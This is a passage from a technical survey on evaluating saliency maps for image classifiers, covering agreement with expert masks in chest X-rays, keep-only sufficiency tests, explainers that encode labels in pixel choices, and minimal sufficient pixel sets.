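A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and each one-point increase in the score means the ratio has doubled. Jaheen mixes in 1% of a uniform map so that the score stays finite when the map assigns nothing to the lesion. If the whole image were used instead of the breast, the map in the small-object example would score about 3.3, because it assigns roughly ten times as much per pixel to the object as to the rest. The correction is imperfect because the highest possible score still rises as the lesion shrinks.

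Position can matter as much as size. Qiu shifted each predicted box, or moved it to a random or central position, without changing its size, then compared the original with the best of these controls. On the ChestX-ray14 collection, CAM and Grad-CAM beat the controls on only two to four of seven findings. Three radiologists beat them on four to seven, so the controls can be beaten. For an enlarged heart, which is always in about the same place, a fixed box got a perfect score.

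*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for product photographs that contained AI edits. It scores maps by pixel average precision, which measures how well a map ranks edited pixels above the others. The best map only matched the score of a soft blob in the middle of the frame.

Qiu's classes have between 79 and 180 boxes each, so averaging over boxes gives common findings more weight than averaging over classes does. Qiu found that the threshold and the rule for turning a mask into a box could each change a result by more than most published differences between methods.

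### The ToyShapes experiment

Lobet and Chiaromonte tested meaningfulness on ToyShapes, a synthetic dataset whose relevant pixels they knew exactly. Each image has four quadrants, and each quadrant may contain a square, a triangle or a circle. Sizes and shades of grey vary, and a quarter of the shapes are outlines. The model has to decide whether the image contains at least one triangle, and the reference mask marks the triangles. (An image without triangles has an empty mask, so its TDR is undefined.)

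They compared Grad-CAM, applied to an ordinary convolutional network, with six versions of their PiNet:

- The default version multiplies its map by the image and adds up the result.
- The soft version adds up the map alone.
- The naive version has a decoder too simple to handle spatial structure.
- The feedback version has a training penalty that discourages the map from changing when the input is the image multiplied by the map.
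- The ensemble version averages ten default PiNets.
- The strong version sees some reference masks during training.

The ordinary network had the same architecture as the PiNets' encoder. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained each version 30 times, with 1,000 new training images and new starting weights each time, and tested it on 1,000 other images. They set aside a fifth of the training images for validation and kept only models that classified at least 98% of these correctly, so a failure to learn the task can't explain bad maps.

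The naive PiNet, the variant mentioned earlier that predicted accurately from random-looking maps, had a detection score near chance at every threshold. Lobet and Chiaromonte attribute this to the encoder, which they say computes the prediction while the decoder merely passes it on. The prediction is a sum over pixels, so any map with the right total gives the right prediction, even if it looks like noise. The other versions have a decoder that builds the map from a coarse grid to a fine one, which makes it hard to produce the right total without also putting the values in sensible places.

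The comparison with Grad-CAM is harder to interpret because thresholding removed most of the lead that the other PiNets had on continuous maps.

Brightness may explain part of that lead, because a faint map gets a low TDR even if it highlights the right place. The maps were scaled by the largest value in the test set, so a few extreme Grad-CAM maps could have made all the others faint. PiNet maps are less prone to this problem because their values come from a function that levels off at 1.

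A user without masks would still notice Grad-CAM's narrower range of good thresholds, but only when aiming for a detection score of at least 0.9. For moderate targets, both methods gave good results over a wide range of thresholds.

Lobet and Chiaromonte tuned the thresholds on the test set because they did not want to assume that masks were available for training. Fitting a single threshold to 1,000 images probably inflates the results very little, but it would be cleaner to choose the threshold on a few images with masks and report results on the rest.

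### Training on reference masks

When some masks are available, the model can learn from them directly, which Lobet and Chiaromonte call strong supervision. They add the distance between the map and the mask to the training loss, so that training penalizes errors in both the label and the map. On ToyShapes, with just 25 masks, or about 3% of the training examples, the strong PiNets reached near-perfect meaningfulness without losing accuracy.

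That is an impressive result for 25 masks, but the Grad-CAM network didn't receive any, so the comparison is unequal. The model would also learn any mistakes in those masks, and it would score higher for repeating them if the test masks had the same mistakes.

Reference masks are less precise for real images than for drawings of triangles. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained 224 chest X-ray classifiers, most of them with a penalty for Grad-CAM maps that fell outside radiologists' boxes, which often include a lot of healthy tissue. Without the penalty, the maps spread so widely that they touched most boxes, but much of their mass was outside them. Increasing the penalty weight from 0.25 to 1 raised the share of mass inside the boxes, but the maps touched fewer boxes. Median accuracy stayed about the same, though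 a few models got worse.

The penalty measured how much of the top half of the map fell outside the boxes, yet a heavier penalty increased that share. The training objective and the improvement in the maps may be less closely connected than they seem.

Training can also raise the scores without using masks. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour classifier to give consistent Grad-CAM maps when an image was cropped or flipped. The pointing game score rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of the map's mass inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. But of three faithfulness scores, insertion improved slightly, deletion got slightly worse and the third didn't change, so there was no consistent sign that the maps described the classifier any better.

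### How good are expert masks?

Medical imaging has some of the most carefully drawn reference masks, and they show how much experts disagree. CheXlocalize is a set of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), two board-certified radiologists drew its reference masks, and three others then marked the same findings as a human benchmark.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, used this benchmark to test two classifiers. The point chosen by the benchmark radiologists fell inside the reference for 89% of 520 findings. The peak of the Grad-CAM map did so for 58% of findings with a convolutional network and 38% with a vision transformer. Both results were well below the radiologists' 89%, which was the right target rather than 100%.

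Results varied so much by finding that an overall average mostly reflects which findings are in the dataset. For the convolutional network, the peak landed inside the radiologist's box for 96% of enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied the training data, but for 5% of cases of thickening of the lining around the lungs at two hospitals in Hanoi.

Experts agree less on the extent of a finding than on a single point. In *CheXthought* (2026), the mean IoU between two clinicians' markings on the same chest X-ray was 0.60, over 56,248 pairs. Agreement was no higher among more experienced doctors, with a median of 0.63 for those in their second year after medical school and 0.60 for senior staff. A map with an IoU of 0.60 would therefore match a clinician's marking about as well as another clinician's does, and aiming for a much higher score would mean fitting the habits of particular annotators.

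The way annotators work can also introduce bias. Qiu notes that a single radiologist drew each box in ChestX-ray14, after seeing a keyword that software had extracted from the written report. A radiologist who has just read "pneumonia" may find the disease more easily than one who hasn't.

### Does the score measure the map or the model?

Even with a perfect mask, a low score can mean either a bad map or a good map of a bad model, as in the earlier litter box example. Baniecki and colleagues go further and argue that agreement with a human mask mainly measures the model rather than the explanation method.

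They showed this by fine-tuning the same chest X-ray classifier in two ways, once to keep its Grad-CAM maps inside the radiologists' masks and once to keep them outside. These are the results for an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the region between the lungs that includes the heart). AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one.

| Version | AUC | Grad-CAM hit rate |
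|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Maps trained to fall inside the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Maps trained to fall outside the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM is the explanation method in every row, and the two fine-tuned versions predict equally well. Grad-CAM would look excellent in a benchmark that used the second version and worthless in one that used the third.

It's less clear what changed inside the network. Fine-tuning may have made it use different evidence, in which case Grad-CAM correctly reflected the change. Or the network may use much the same evidence as before, but with altered gradients that make Grad-CAM's maps misleading. Baniecki and colleagues cite earlier work that manipulated maps without any loss of accuracy. The experiment shows that the hit rate measures the model and method together, but it doesn't rule out that Grad-CAM's maps were wrong.

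Unmanipulated models show a similar pattern. *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) compared explanation maps for 85 bird classifiers with outlines of the birds. The maps of more accurate classifiers matched the outlines better, with a correlation of 0.93 for LIME and 0.92 for SmoothGrad. Each method was the same for all 85 classifiers, so the differences came from the classifiers.

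Comparing methods on a single model avoids the problem only if the model relies on what the mask contains. In the toy cat example, the model is fixed, yet P scores 1.00 and C scores 0.42, although C marks the two largest terms in the model's formula and P leaves out the litter box.

Qiu tested PACE, a method that multiplies a classifier's CAM map by a second map, which shows how unusual each part of the X-ray is compared with the same part in other people. The second map comes from a separate network trained without disease labels. When Qiu compared boxes of equal area, PACE matched the radiologists' boxes better than the ordinary maps did. But it was the least faithful of the three methods when Qiu covered parts of the image to see what the classifier used. The second network helped to find the disease, which is useful, but its map doesn't explain the classifier.

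Disagreement with people can also be harmless. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about images, describes a model that used the surface and lines of a sports court while people looked at the players. The court was good evidence, and the model's answer was correct.

Still, human masks are relevant to what models use. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026), deleting the regions people had marked affected a classifier of photographic composition much more than deleting random regions of the same size. Deleting the regions in some masks that matched the human ones less closely had an even larger effect, partly because those masks covered more of the image. A human mask is therefore a reasonable first guess about what a good model uses, but a poor standard for judging whether a map is accurate.

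### Planted and synthetic references

One reply to Baniecki and colleagues is to use a reference that describes what the model relies on. For the toy model, this would be a six-pixel mask covering the head, the body and the litter box. The detection scores against this mask are 0.67 for P, 0.33 for H, 0.67 for C and 0 for W. C now scores the same as P because each map highlights four of the six relevant pixels and no background. This still slightly underrates C, since a mask of zeros and ones can't show that the box counts for twice as much as the body.

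Nobody can extract such a mask from a real network, but a tester can create one by planting a pattern, like the trigger in the backdoor benchmark described earlier. If adding the trigger changes the prediction, the tester has direct evidence that the model uses it. But a planted pattern may be much easier to find than ordinary evidence. A method could locate a bright square in a corner and still do badly at locating the features that distinguish two species of bird.

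Planting something with a generative model is less precise. Kuturin and colleagues took 368 photographs in which an AI tool had edited a marked region, used those regions as masks, and compared the pixels before and after editing. The median share of the changed area that lay outside the marked region was 34.5% for one of the three image generators, and 1.14% and 0.19% for the other two. In 37 photographs, more of the change was outside the region than inside it. If a detector responded to those outside changes, a correct map would get a low score. Recomputing the masks from the changed pixels would fix part of this, but a detector may also respond to subtle statistical traces that don't have a clear boundary.

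Fully synthetic data like ToyShapes gives exact masks of what determines the label, but these may not match what the network uses. A network could recognize a triangle from one corner, and an accurate map of that corner would get a low TDR because the mask contains the whole triangle. Baniecki and colleagues recommend caution, citing experiments in which networks did not use the important features that researchers had built into synthetic data. Planted triggers are better in this respect because the tester can verify that the model responds to them. Synthetic data is more useful for showing gross failures, such as the naive PiNet's random-looking maps.

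### Scoring the model and the explainer together

Baniecki and colleagues propose a different solution, which is to accept that the score describes a combination of model and explainer and to measure how far that score can move. They fine-tune one copy of the model so that its maps match the masks, and another so that its maps avoid them. The result is

gap = average over images of [D(map from the first copy, mask) − D(map from the second copy, mask)]

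where D is either the share of mass inside the mask or rank accuracy. A large gap means that training can easily push the maps towards or away from what experts would mark.

The experiment covered three networks with four attribution methods each. For a Swin transformer with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, the gap in rank accuracy was 0.24. The two copies of the network had AUCs of 0.724 and 0.723, so their overall performance would not have distinguished them. For a DenseNet, a convolutional network, no gap was larger than 0.06.

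A small gap suggests that a method's maps are hard to manipulate only if the fine-tuning worked. Most gaps were close to zero for layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the prediction score back through the network layer by layer. But Baniecki and colleagues say the fine-tuning performed poorly for this method, so the small gaps may not mean that its maps are robust.

Jaheen uses controls, without fine-tuning, to separate the effect of the model from that of the explanation method. The study tests whether maps locate breast cancers less well in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour. The Grad-CAM peak hit 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in others. But dense breasts in this dataset had more calcifications, tiny specks that all the methods marked less well than solid lumps. Adjusting for differences like this removed about half or more of each gap in energy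 lift.

Two of the controls suggest that part of the original gap came from the classifiers. When Jaheen replaced the trained weights with random ones, the gap disappeared, so the image alone hadn't caused it. Jaheen also filled in each lesion with surrounding tissue and measured how far the malignancy score fell, compared with filling in similar areas elsewhere. By this measure, the classifiers relied less on the lesions in dense breasts. An accurate map should mark a lesion less if the classifier relies on it less. This kind of check takes little effort and makes a low meaningfulness score much easier to interpret.

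### Do matching maps help people?

People often justify heatmaps in medicine by saying that a doctor will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image. This only works if heatmaps for wrong predictions look different from heatmaps for correct ones.

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether how strongly a map concentrated on the chest, after correcting for the chest's size, separated correct positive findings from false alarms. They used 303,768 decisions per model from hospitals in the United States and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the positive findings were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

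At the hospital that supplied the training data, the maps hardly helped. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, concentration on the chest scored 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer, while the models' confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's maps were informative, at 0.62, but confidence was still better, at 0.69. Adding the maps to a detector that already used confidence improved its score by at most about 0.01.

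In Hanoi, 57% of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50%. At the original hospital, selecting findings by map concentration was slightly worse than keeping all of them.

The chest is a very broad reference region, so a map can concentrate on it and still miss the disease completely. A tighter reference might work better, but a hospital using the model has no outline of the lesion, and when the model raises a false alarm, there is no lesion to outline. The study is strong evidence against using anatomical plausibility as an automatic warning. It is weaker evidence about what a radiologist could do with the same map, because a radiologist could notice things that this measure ignores.

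Experiments with people are smaller. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports an expert study in which participants who worked with a model reached 81.7% accuracy with saliency maps and 75% without them. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Chapagai and colleagues also cite a randomized study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

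*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments on whether maps help people predict what a classifier will do. Participants saw a few examples, with or without explanations, and guessed the classifier's output on new images. A control group received maps of whatever stood out visually in the image, computed without the classifier. This group did worse than people who received no maps.

That result is a warning about judging maps by how well they match human masks. An animal usually stands out from its background, so a map computed without the model could match the animal's outline quite well and get a good meaningfulness score. Such a map couldn't show participants what the classifier was using, which they needed to know. None of these experiments varied how closely the maps matched a human mask while keeping the model the same, so they don't show whether a higher meaningfulness score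 makes a map more useful.

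## Measuring sufficiency with only the highlighted pixels

A sufficiency test compares the model's output on only the highlighted pixels with its output on the original image, so it needs no reference mask. If the model relies on a litter box, highlighting the box raises the map's score.

### The keep-only test

The basic procedure is the keep-only test, which has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original image and record the predicted class and its score.
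2. Turn the map into a mask of highlighted pixels, using a threshold or a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels.
3. Keep the highlighted pixels as they are and put the replacement value everywhere else.
4. Run the same model on the result. Record the new predicted class and the new score of the original class.

Keeping only the highlighted pixels and replacing the rest gives one point on an insertion curve, provided both use the same replacement value. A tester can score the result by whether the predicted class stays the same, how far the target score drops, or what share of the original confidence remains. These are the results for the toy cat image, whose full score is 3.5.

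| Map | Pixels kept | New score | Drop | Share of score kept | Share of probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (whole cat) | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| H (head) | 2 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| C (head and litter box) | 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| W (every pixel) | 16 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

P, H and C all keep the label "cat" because their scores stay above 0, so checking the class alone can't separate them. Comparing the drops in score puts C first, since its score drops least. If the tester requires a map to keep at least half of the original score, C passes, while P and H fail.

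That last result depends on the scale. When the model's confidence is measured as a probability, even H keeps more than half of it. Both scales are valid, but "half the confidence" is ambiguous unless the tester names the scale.

W gets a perfect result on every measure because it hides nothing, so a sufficiency score should always come with the size of the map. P and C each keep four pixels, so comparing them is fair. H is harder to rank because it loses the most score but is also the only pair of pixels that keeps the label.

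The tester should also run the model on a completely blank image. The toy model gives it a score of −2.5, so it outputs "not cat". Any photograph that the model labels "not cat" therefore passes the same-class test with an empty map, and the same can happen with any two-class detector. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, accept that the explanation is the empty set if a fully masked image already gets the original class. This is logically consistent but not very informative, so it makes sense to report results separately for each class.

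### Recursive prediction and the accuracy shift

Lobet and Chiaromonte's recursive prediction works without a threshold, because it multiplies the image by the map. They summarize the results over a test set as an accuracy shift:

accuracy shift = accuracy on the multiplied images − accuracy on the original images

Some drop is expected, since the multiplied image is sparser than the original and distorted. On ToyShapes, the triangle-detection task, Lobet and Chiaromonte found the smallest shifts for the ensembles of ten PiNets, which were also by far the most consistent over 30 training runs. The feedback variant came next. The naive decoder, whose maps looked random, had large drops. Results for most of the other variants varied a lot between runs.

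Lobet and Chiaromonte suggest that averaging ten maps keeps what the networks' maps have in common, which is more likely to be enough for a prediction. The feedback variant had an advantage over the others because its training penalty already involved running the network on multiplied images.

They also compare recursive accuracy with the accuracy of always answering "triangle", the more common answer. A network that scores below this baseline tends to answer "no triangle" when given the multiplied image, so its map has probably removed the triangles.

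The comparison with Grad-CAM is harder to interpret because Grad-CAM's multiplied images went into an ordinary convolutional network, while each PiNet's went back into that PiNet. A difference in the accuracy shift could therefore come from the maps or from how well each network handles darkened images. The shift may also reflect context robustness, because a PiNet computes a new map from the multiplied image and bases its new prediction on that map.

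Accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and after multiplication 5 correct predictions become wrong and 5 wrong ones become correct. Accuracy is still 90%, so the shift is 0, but 10 predictions have changed. Agreement, the share of images that keep their predicted class, is 90%. Agreement is the better measure of sufficiency because sufficiency means reproducing the model's prediction, whether or not it was correct. Agreement also doesn't require labels.

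This probably made little difference on ToyShapes. If a two-class model is 98% accurate, at most 2% of the images can change from wrong to right, so the share of changed predictions can exceed the drop in accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The gap could be much larger for a classifier like the one in the breast MRI study, which had an accuracy of 0.57.

Continuous maps cause a more serious problem because they dim the image without hiding anything. A map with the value 0.5 everywhere halves the brightness of every pixel. If the network handles dark images well, its prediction stays the same and the map passes the test without selecting any pixels. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) argues that pixel selection must be binary because a continuous mask removes no information from the network's input. A pixel multiplied by 0.01 looks black to a person, but a network could in principle scale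 it back up.

The PiNets on ToyShapes produce their map values with a sigmoid function, which approaches 0 without reaching it. No pixel disappears completely unless the tester applies a threshold, so a map may pass without being selective. Conversely, a map that marks exactly the right pixels, but only with the value 0.05, may fail because the image multiplied by the map is too dark to recognize. Thresholding the map first fixes both problems, but the tester has to choose the threshold. The naive decoder failed even without a threshold, so the continuous test can catch bad maps, but a pass is weak evidence that a map is selective.

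### Maps that encode the answer

Lobet and Chiaromonte relate the naive PiNet's uninformative maps to an earlier finding about explainers that learn to select pixels. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that such an explainer can encode the answer in its choice of pixels, even if the pixels themselves contain almost no evidence.

These methods train two networks together. A selector takes the whole image and chooses a few pixels, and a predictor classifies the image from those pixels, with all the others masked. Training rewards accurate predictions from few pixels. This is meant to make the selector find the most informative pixels, but it can succeed more easily by classifying the image itself and encoding the class in the positions of the pixels it chooses. For example, it can choose a pixel in the top row for a 3 and one in the bottom row for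 an 8, and the predictor only has to learn which position stands for which digit.

Jethani and colleagues let a method called L2X select only one of the 784 pixels in each image of MNIST's handwritten digits, and it still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. They also prove that, when the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of selected pixels never selects more than one.

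To detect whether a method encodes the class in its choice of pixels, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator called EVAL-X. During training, each pixel had a 50% chance of being kept, regardless of the image, so the pattern of kept pixels gave no clue to the class and EVAL-X had to learn from the pixel values. The researchers then gave EVAL-X the pixels that each method had selected.

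| Method | Accuracy with the method's own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is about chance. INVASE can select a different number of pixels for each image. BASE-X is a control that Jethani and colleagues built to resemble their method, REAL-X, except that it trains the selector and predictor together. REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, like the evaluator, so the predictor cannot learn a code based on which pixels the selector chooses.

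EVAL-X has a limitation when maps are very small. Its training keeps each of 784 pixels with a probability of 50%, which practically never leaves just one, so the evaluator was trained on almost no images like those L2X produced. This could explain some of the drop. It doesn't vindicate L2X, though, because the brightness of one pixel can't plausibly identify a digit 96% of the time.

The same thing happened on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X (chance is about 50%). Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X.

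Encoding is mainly a danger when the network that scores the map could have learned the code. ROAR trains a new model, which can learn the code. The keep-only test is much safer because it uses the original model with its weights fixed. If a map of the toy cat image highlighted one background pixel as a code for "cat", the toy model would give it a score of −2.5 and the map would fail.

Even with a fixed model, the outline of the kept region can carry information on its own. A classifier may well label a cat-shaped piece of wallpaper on a black background as a cat. One way to check is to fill the kept region with a flat colour and run the model again. If it still outputs "cat", the shape is at least partly responsible for the prediction.

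"Encoding" was at first defined only by examples. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gave a general definition based on conditional dependence. Roughly, a map encodes if knowing which pixels the explainer chose helps predict the label even when the values of those pixels are already known. EVAL-X doesn't catch every case of encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations of text classifiers that used nothing from the classifier except its predicted labels but still scored well on EVAL-X.

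A newer remedy changes the replacement value. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) point out in *Hide&Seek* that a fixed value such as zero can reveal information about the input it replaces. In their synthetic tests, the sign of one number determines which of the other inputs matter, so that number is important in every example. But a selector can replace it with zero whenever it is positive, for example, and the predictor learns that zero means "positive". INVASE marked the number as important in only about 51% of examples and L2X in about 58%, when both should have marked it in all of them.

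Hide&Seek replaces hidden values with random draws from the values that each input takes in the data. It also blends instead of switching:

new value = m · original value + (1 − m) · random value

where m is the map's value for that input. This goes some way towards solving the dimming problem, since a low m buries the original value in noise, while multiplying by m only shrinks it. Hide&Seek's median result on the important number was 100%. REAL-X also got 100%, but took 76 seconds for training and explanation in a typical run, compared with 5 for Hide&Seek.

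It isn't clear how well this would work on photographs. Hide&Seek draws each input separately, and Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor could still find the replaced values by learning how the inputs are normally related. They found no leakage when they correlated the 11 inputs of their synthetic data. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually very similar, so independent random pixels would stand out as speckles. Their only image test used the 3s and 8s from MNIST. Hide&Seek and REAL-X were the only methods that consistently marked the arcs on the left that distinguish an 8 from a 3, but they judged this by looking at examples, with no reference to score against.

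### Minimal sufficient sets

The keep-only test takes a map as given. It is also possible to work in the other direction and search for a set of pixels that passes. A minimal sufficient set reproduces the predicted class on its own and stops doing so if any part of it is taken away. (MiSuRe applies a similar idea to segmentation models.)

In the toy cat image, H is a minimal sufficient set, because the head alone scores 0.5 and half a head scores −2.5. P and C are sufficient but not minimal, since each would still pass without the body or the box. The body and the litter box together form another minimal set, which scores 1 + 2 − 2.5 = 0.5 and fails if either part is missing. This set shares no pixels with H, is twice as large, and leaves out the head, which has the most weight. A minimal set is therefore not always the smallest one, and a tool that returns one minimal set may be leaving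 out others that give the same answer.

Kelly and Chockler define several kinds of set, all of them minimal in the sense that no smaller part would do.

| Kind of set | Condition | Example in the toy image |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Keeping only this set gives the original class | Both head pixels |
| Necessary | Hiding only this set changes the class | One head pixel and one box pixel |
| Complete | The set is both sufficient and necessary | Both head pixels and one box pixel |
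| Multi-context sufficient | Keeping this set gives the original class under every masking in a chosen collection | Both head pixels |

The head is sufficient but not necessary, because the body and box together can replace it. To change the class, a tester has to hide the head and either the body or the box. Hiding one pixel of each of those two parts is enough, because a part counts as visible only when both of its pixels are intact.

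For the multi-context row, the collection is every combination of showing some of the other pixels and hiding the rest. The head passes because nothing in the toy model can lower the score. A multi-context sufficient set must contain an ordinary sufficient set whenever the collection includes hiding everything else. (Kelly and Chockler state this the other way round in one of their lemmas, which appears to be a slip.)

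Checking whether a set is minimal and sufficient is co-NP-complete, so there is no known method that is fast in every case. Kelly and Chockler therefore use a greedy approximation, built on a tool called ReX:

1. Record the original class and the model's confidence in it. Choose a number δ (delta) between 0 and 1, and multiply the confidence by δ to get the target.
2. Rank all the pixels. ReX ranks them by "responsibility", an estimate of how much causal influence each pixel has on the class.
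3. Prepare two images, one fully masked and one an untouched copy of the original.
4. Take the next pixel in the ranking. Reveal it in the masked image and hide it in the copy.
5. Stop if the first image gets the original class with at least the target confidence and the second image gets a different class. Otherwise, go back to step 4.

Suppose the ranking for the toy image is the head, then the box, then the body, and confidence is the probability of "cat". With δ = 0.5, the search stops after the two head pixels and one box pixel. With δ = 0.9, it adds the second box pixel and returns map C. With δ = 1, it includes all six pixels of the head, box and body. The threshold can therefore change the explanation as much as the ranking does.

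These conditions describe a complete set. Kelly and Chockler also report smaller sufficient sets, presumably found earlier in the search, as soon as the model assigns the right class to the first image.

The search never removes a pixel it has added. If the ranking starts with ten background pixels, all ten stay in the result, so the set is sufficient but may be far from minimal. The search also tests only two images per step, so it doesn't verify that the predicted class would stay the same for every other combination of visible pixels.

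### How large the sets are

A poor ranking adds unnecessary pixels, so the size of the final set can be used to compare attribution methods. Kelly and Chockler ran the search with rankings from ReX, LIME and Grad-CAM, using three classifiers and three collections of photographs. The average sufficient set had 2,173 pixels (about 4% of the image) for ReX and 7,036.5 pixels (about 14%) for LIME.

The size of Grad-CAM's sufficient sets depended heavily on the network. They averaged about 2,561 pixels on ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 30,465 (about 60% of the image) on Swin, a transformer. Swin doesn't seem to need that many pixels, because ReX found very small sufficient sets for it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Grad-CAM's ranking of the pixels is the more likely cause. Grad-CAM was designed for the last convolutional layer of a network and may adapt poorly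 to a transformer.

ReX is designed to approximate minimal sufficient sets, which makes its win less surprising. LIME divides the image into regions and scores each region as a whole, so its ranking can't separate the useful pixels in a region from the rest. The differences between the methods mostly disappear under a stricter test, which requires matching the original confidence exactly with a complete set. For this, ReX needed 53% of the image, LIME 54% and Grad-CAM 59%.

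A small set of pixels can be sufficient to preserve a model's classification even when most of the confidence is lost. ResNet50 classified one photograph as a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. Given only a tiny sufficient set of pixels, the model still chose "washbasin", but with a confidence of 0.04, a drop of about 93%. Among 1,000 classes, 0.04 can be enough to rank first, so this set would pass a test that checked only the class.

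The model's confidence on the complete set for the same photograph was 0.757, higher than on the full image. Without those pixels, the model classified the image as "toilet seat". To bring the confidence back down to exactly 0.6, the search had to add pixels until the set covered 82% of the image. Kelly and Chockler call these "adjustment pixels". Here they lowered the model's confidence in "washbasin", even though the model classified them as a washbasin when it received them alone.

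Another weakness is that adding pixels to a sufficient set can change the classification. ResNet50 classified a full photograph as "ladybug", and a small set of its pixels was sufficient for the same answer. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph (Kelly and Chockler give the number as 10 in a caption and 20 in the text) changed the answer to "adolescent newt".

An ordinary sufficient set guarantees the class only for the background the tester used. The class can change if slightly more of the image is visible, so the multi-context definition is useful. Testers can get some of its benefit with little computation by keeping the set visible, revealing random selections of the other pixels and counting how often the class stays the same.

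### Sets that are proved sufficient

Random checks can miss a combination of pixel values that changes the class. A verifier, which is software that proves statements about a neural network's output, can show that no such combination exists. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) calls a set of pixels sufficient if the class stays the same whatever values the other pixels take, within a chosen distance of the original image. A single query to the verifier can determine whether a given set is sufficient.

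Finding a minimal set takes many verifier queries. The procedure starts with all the pixels, which are trivially sufficient, and tries to remove them one at a time. It removes a pixel only if the verifier proves that the remaining pixels still guarantee the class. At the end, every pixel left is needed for the guarantee. This is a stronger result than that of the ReX search, which may include pixels that have no effect.

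The guarantee depends on the distance by which the other pixels may change. In the toy image, the head is sufficient for any values of the other pixels, because the score can't fall below 0.5. Proofs for real networks usually allow only small changes, so the other pixels still look much the same. The keep-only test measures a different property, because it removes the rest of the image. If small changes to every pixel at once can't change the network's prediction, then even the empty set is "sufficient" at that distance, however much of the cat the network needs for its prediction. A published set therefore needs to be reported with its distance, just as a keep-only result needs to be reported with its replacement value.

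Kelly and Chockler prove that their multi-context sets are equivalent to the explanations used in logic-based work when the collection covers every possible input. So the two lines of research have the same goal. The ReX search works on any classifier and takes about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50, but it doesn't prove anything about images it hasn't tested. The verifier gives a proof, but it needs access to the network's internals and a great many queries.

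### Sufficient sets that people can't recognize

Even a set of pixels that clearly reproduces the model's prediction may be useless to a person looking at it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, searched for small sufficient sets in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Starting from the full image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the model's confidence the least. The pixels that stayed unmasked longest formed the set.

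Carter and colleagues then kept 5% of each image, or about 51 pixels. The table shows the accuracies on the test images. Its last two columns are for new networks they trained from the start on images with only 5% of the pixels kept.

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
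| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The original networks were almost as accurate with only the 5% of pixels that the search had chosen as with the full image, and on average they were slightly more confident. Four people classified 100 of these sparse images and got 19.2% right, where chance is 10%. People get about 94% right on the full images.

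Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a model finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that mean nothing to a person. They found it on ImageNet too, where the Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.14% of the image to be at least 90% confident. Many of the pixels were near the borders. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

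Carter and colleagues argue that these sparse patterns are real regularities in the data, since new networks trained on them could classify new test images. The encoding problem complicates this argument, because the search chose the pixels using a network that had already processed the whole image, for test images as well as training images. The positions of the chosen pixels might therefore reveal the class, and a new network could learn to classify images from those positions, as it can with ROAR.

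Consistent with this, the pixels selected for one ResNet18 gave 94.8% accuracy with that network but only 25.8% with a second ResNet18 that had different random starting weights. A network trained on the selected pixels could use them, but one trained on ordinary photographs mostly couldn't. Carter and colleagues interpret the poor transfer differently, as a sign that networks can rely on many statistical patterns and that each relies on different ones. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, but testing the selected pixels on a network trained on randomly masked images, as EVAL-X does, would help.

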